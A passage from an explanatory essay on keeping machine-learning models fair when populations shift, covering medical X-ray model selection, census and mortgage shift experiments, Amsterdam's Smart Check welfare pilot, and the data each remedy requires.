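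The statistical evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-93}$ when comparing the better of the two rules with the smallest-gap rule. The test they name cannot produce a p-value that small from 42 results per rule, so they seem to have applied it to 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the averages. In that case, more resampling would shrink the p-value without adding evidence. The 42 combinations also share models and patients, so their results are not independent.

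Yang and colleagues caution that a model can encode a patient's group without using it, and that some group information is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer. The fairer models also did worse on other measures. For example, when the task was to recognise healthy X-rays, models with a smaller gap between age groups had a larger difference in calibration between those groups. Yang and colleagues also doubt that any model can withstand every possible shift, and say that developers may need to know something about how the data will change.

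In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea behind the rule. If a disease is more common in one group, the diagnosis itself carries information about the group. Suppose half of group 1 and 30% of an equally large group 2 are ill. Someone who saw only a perfect model's diagnoses and guessed "group 1" for the ill and "group 2" for the healthy would be right 60% of the time. Removing that information from the diagnoses forces the model to make errors.

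They compared ordinary training with two ways of removing information about the group. The first removes all of it. The second removes only the information that remains among people with the same outcome, so the model can still reflect different base rates.

| Data | Training | AUC | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Income (Adult) | Remove all group information | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
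| Income (Adult) | Remove it within each outcome | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Remove all group information | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Remove it within each outcome | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Crime rates of communities | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Crime rates of communities | Remove all group information | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
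| Crime rates of communities | Remove it within each outcome | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The first kind of removal, which takes out all group information, nearly closed the parity gap but widened the equalised odds gap on all three datasets. The second kind narrowed the equalised odds gap on two of them. The first kind generally does not hold when the groups' base rates change, but Parikh and colleagues prove that the second does, provided that people with the same outcome still look the same to the model.

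These results don't refute the selection rule. Yang and colleagues considered only models with nearly the best AUC, which would have excluded all three models in the table that encode no group information. Picking a model that encodes somewhat less group information than its rivals is also a much milder step than removing all of it. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier removal methods seemed to help because they didn't actually remove the information, which would fit DANN's good results. The rule could be refined by measuring encoding separately among patients with the same diagnosis, but this would need testing.

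Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, offer partial support. They erased the demographic information that a linear classifier could extract from two X-ray networks' features. Before erasure, models tested on the Californian data classified ill patients as healthy more often when they were under 40 than when they were in the largest age group. Erasure cut this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 points for one network and from 13.6 to 10.1 for the other, while AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. For the first network, however, patients over 80 went from slightly better served than the largest group to slightly worse served.

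Askari and Golnari trained and tested within one dataset at a time, so their results don't show whether the improvement would carry over to another hospital. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) puts forward the hypothesis that the benefit of such methods under shift depends on what caused the bias and on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. None of these three studies repeats the test that matters most here, which is to choose at one hospital and measure the gap at others. The least-encoding rule is therefore a promising way to break ties between medical imaging models, and I would not yet extend it to lending. (MEDFAIR's tests on outside X-rays, described earlier, compared training algorithms rather than this rule.)

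### Other regions and later years

Black and colleagues ran a small shift experiment with the same four kinds of model they had used to demonstrate d-hacking. They trained and tested mortgage models in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and applied them to a more rural part of the region. They also trained and tested income models in California and applied them to Tennessee. The gaps below are demographic parity gaps.

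| Data | Model | Accuracy at home | Accuracy elsewhere | Gap at home | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Decision tree | 88.98% | 90.09% | 6.81% | 12.07% |
| Mortgages | Logistic regression | 81.89% | 91.82% | 8.69% | 30.63% |
| Mortgages | Random forest | 91.34% | 94.65% | 1.02% | 5.94% |
| Mortgages | Support vector machine | 91.34% | 92.92% | 1.12% | 2.68% |
| Income | Decision tree | 73.95% | 70.01% | 7.83% | 10.22% |
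| Income | Logistic regression | 78.97% | 77.86% | 3.52% | 9.66% |
| Income | Random forest | 80.29% | 77.12% | 8.81% | 12.74% |
| Income | Support vector machine | 78.54% | 76.27% | 3.26% | 11.48% |

All eight gaps grew. The most worrying result is the logistic regression for mortgages. Its gap more than tripled while its accuracy rose by ten points, so a lender who monitored only accuracy would have considered the move a success.

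Black and colleagues emphasise that the fairest model changed on both datasets. This is weaker evidence, because the two fairest models in the original location were practically tied each time, within 0.3 points of each other. Part of the jump in the logistic regression's gap may also come from unstable training, since that gap varied widely between random splits of the mortgage data even when the location stayed the same.

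Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) ran a much broader test in *Retiring Adult*, using new datasets they built from US census surveys. They trained a model in one state to predict whether people earn more than \$50,000, and tested it in the other 49. Both accuracy and the racial parity gap varied substantially across states, and either could go up or down. Group thresholds that achieved parity in the training state often didn't achieve it in others.

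Changes over time had a smaller effect. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate each year to 2018, but its parity gap hardly changed. The same was true with each of three fairness methods. Ding and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. The result is reassuring about slow change, but those four years included no recession, and a lender whose policies or customers change abruptly can't count on the same stability.

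### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A carefully chosen model can fail even in the city it was built for, as happened in Amsterdam. The city developed Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model and had the city run tests on the underlying data. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features and leaving out gender, nationality and age.

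The training data differed from the population, since more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. The labels also came from caseworkers' judgements, which could be biased.

The city measured fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. This was practical because it required outcomes only for people who were flagged. In a first test on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had a different bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

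To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among cases labelled worthy of investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and promised to monitor it closely.

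The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents before the reweighting, and that the reweighting increased the difference. The city had never looked for this bias.

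The journalists and the city gave conflicting accounts of the pilot's overall performance. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding real problems. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to perform better than the old process, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The pilot was small enough that the reversal in bias may be partly noise. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the difference of 3.3 points would have a margin of error of 3.6 points. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the flagging threshold was too low because the training data contained so many cases worth investigating. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of people flagged, but the low threshold does not explain why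 the bias changed direction.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. Stopping was defensible, given how intrusive a welfare investigation can be. But the city went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased, and it had no comparable plan to correct that bias.

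### What each remedy requires

No remedy works for every kind of shift. They differ mainly in what the developer has to know about the shift in advance.

| Remedy | What the developer must know or have |
|---|---|
| Validate in the place of use | Cases from there, with outcomes and group labels |
| Validate at several sites | Labelled data from sites that resemble the place of use |
| Choose by the worst case | How far the population could move |
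| Guarantee fairness under a stated shift | Which characteristic's shares will change, and within what range |
| Monitor and choose again | Nothing in advance, but decisions, group labels and eventually outcomes |

Local validation is the most dependable option because it detects any kind of shift that has already happened. It doesn't always need much data. With 200 creditworthy applicants from group 2 and 800 from group 1 in the new region, C's gap of 0.15 would have a margin of error of about 0.08, small enough to show that the gap exceeds 0.05. However, the lender has to wait to see who repays. Yang and colleagues point out that, as of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of clinical AI, so a hospital could buy a model that nobody had tested on patients like its own.

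Local data can also improve the model. In the census study, thresholds set for the whole country gave 79.2% accuracy, while models and thresholds fitted state by state gave 80.2%. Both approaches left almost no national parity gap. The ordinary models improved by about as much when trained by state, so nearly all of the gain came from training the models locally.

A developer with several validation sites has to decide how to combine their results. In the lending example, B has a gap of 0.10 in both places, while C has gaps of 0.04 and 0.15. C has the smaller average (0.095), but B has the smaller worst case. The worst case seems the better guide if the lender doesn't know where it will expand next, since a small gap in one region doesn't help applicants in another. Neither rule helps with a region unlike any of the sites. Missing labels also limit validation across sites, as only two of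 the six X-ray datasets recorded race.

A developer with data from only one site can simulate others. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reweights existing data to match different group shares. The lender could give each of group 2's creditworthy applicants a weight of 0.59 if they have a long credit history and 1.85 if they have a short one, so that the validation mix matches that of the new region. The lender would then estimate C's gap there as 0.15 before making any loans. This works only if C's acceptance rate for each kind of applicant stays the same and the lender has anticipated that the mix of credit histories might change.

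Worst-case methods don't require the developer to name what will change. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the largest gap in any population within a set distance of the sample. In 10,000 trials, each using a sample of 1,000 people from a credit dataset, this figure usually exceeded the true gap, as it should. But the developer has to set the distance, and can't tell from applicants' data how much future applicants will differ from past ones. If the distance is too large, the lender will reject useful models to guard against changes that won't happen.

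Giguere and colleagues (2022) offer a guarantee for a narrower problem. Their method, Shifty, adapts the Seldonian safety test described earlier to the population after the shift. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the user specifies what share of the population each kind of person makes up where the model will be used, either exactly or as a range.

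For example, the lender might state that between 40% and 60% of group 2's creditworthy applicants in the new region have short histories. C's gap would then be between 0.07 and 0.15. If the share is 60%, a simple 95% upper bound on the gap is about 0.22, so C would fail a limit of 0.10. The guarantee covers only the stated change, so it would no longer apply if short histories also came to mean something different in the new region.

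Choosing among finished models also has a limit that retraining does not. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compared Shifty with a method that adjusts the training data for the expected shift and trains a new model. Both were fairer than ordinary fair training. The retrained model was the fairer of the two, with similar or higher accuracy, even though Shifty was given the exact test distribution. The retraining method's developers ran the comparison, but their explanation is sensible. If every candidate learned from the old population, the best model for the new population may not be among them.

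The lender can monitor the model without a forecast, but it needs to interpret any alarm correctly. Suppose 1,400 people from group 1 and 600 from group 2 apply each quarter. The rise in A's parity gap from 0.25 to 0.33 would exceed its margin of error of 0.06, so the lender would notice it within a quarter. Yet in that example A treated creditworthy applicants exactly as before, and only the base rate had changed. To find out whether the equal opportunity gap has changed, the lender would need to approve a random sample of the applicants A would reject and record whether they repay, as suggested earlier for checking labels.

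Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A lender who tests once a month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. A rule for choosing a model again should therefore set a stricter significance level or require a second sample to confirm the change. It should also state who decides, which candidates the lender will reconsider and what process will replace the model in the meantime. The lender should hold that process to the same fairness test as the model, because it could be less fair than the model it replaces.
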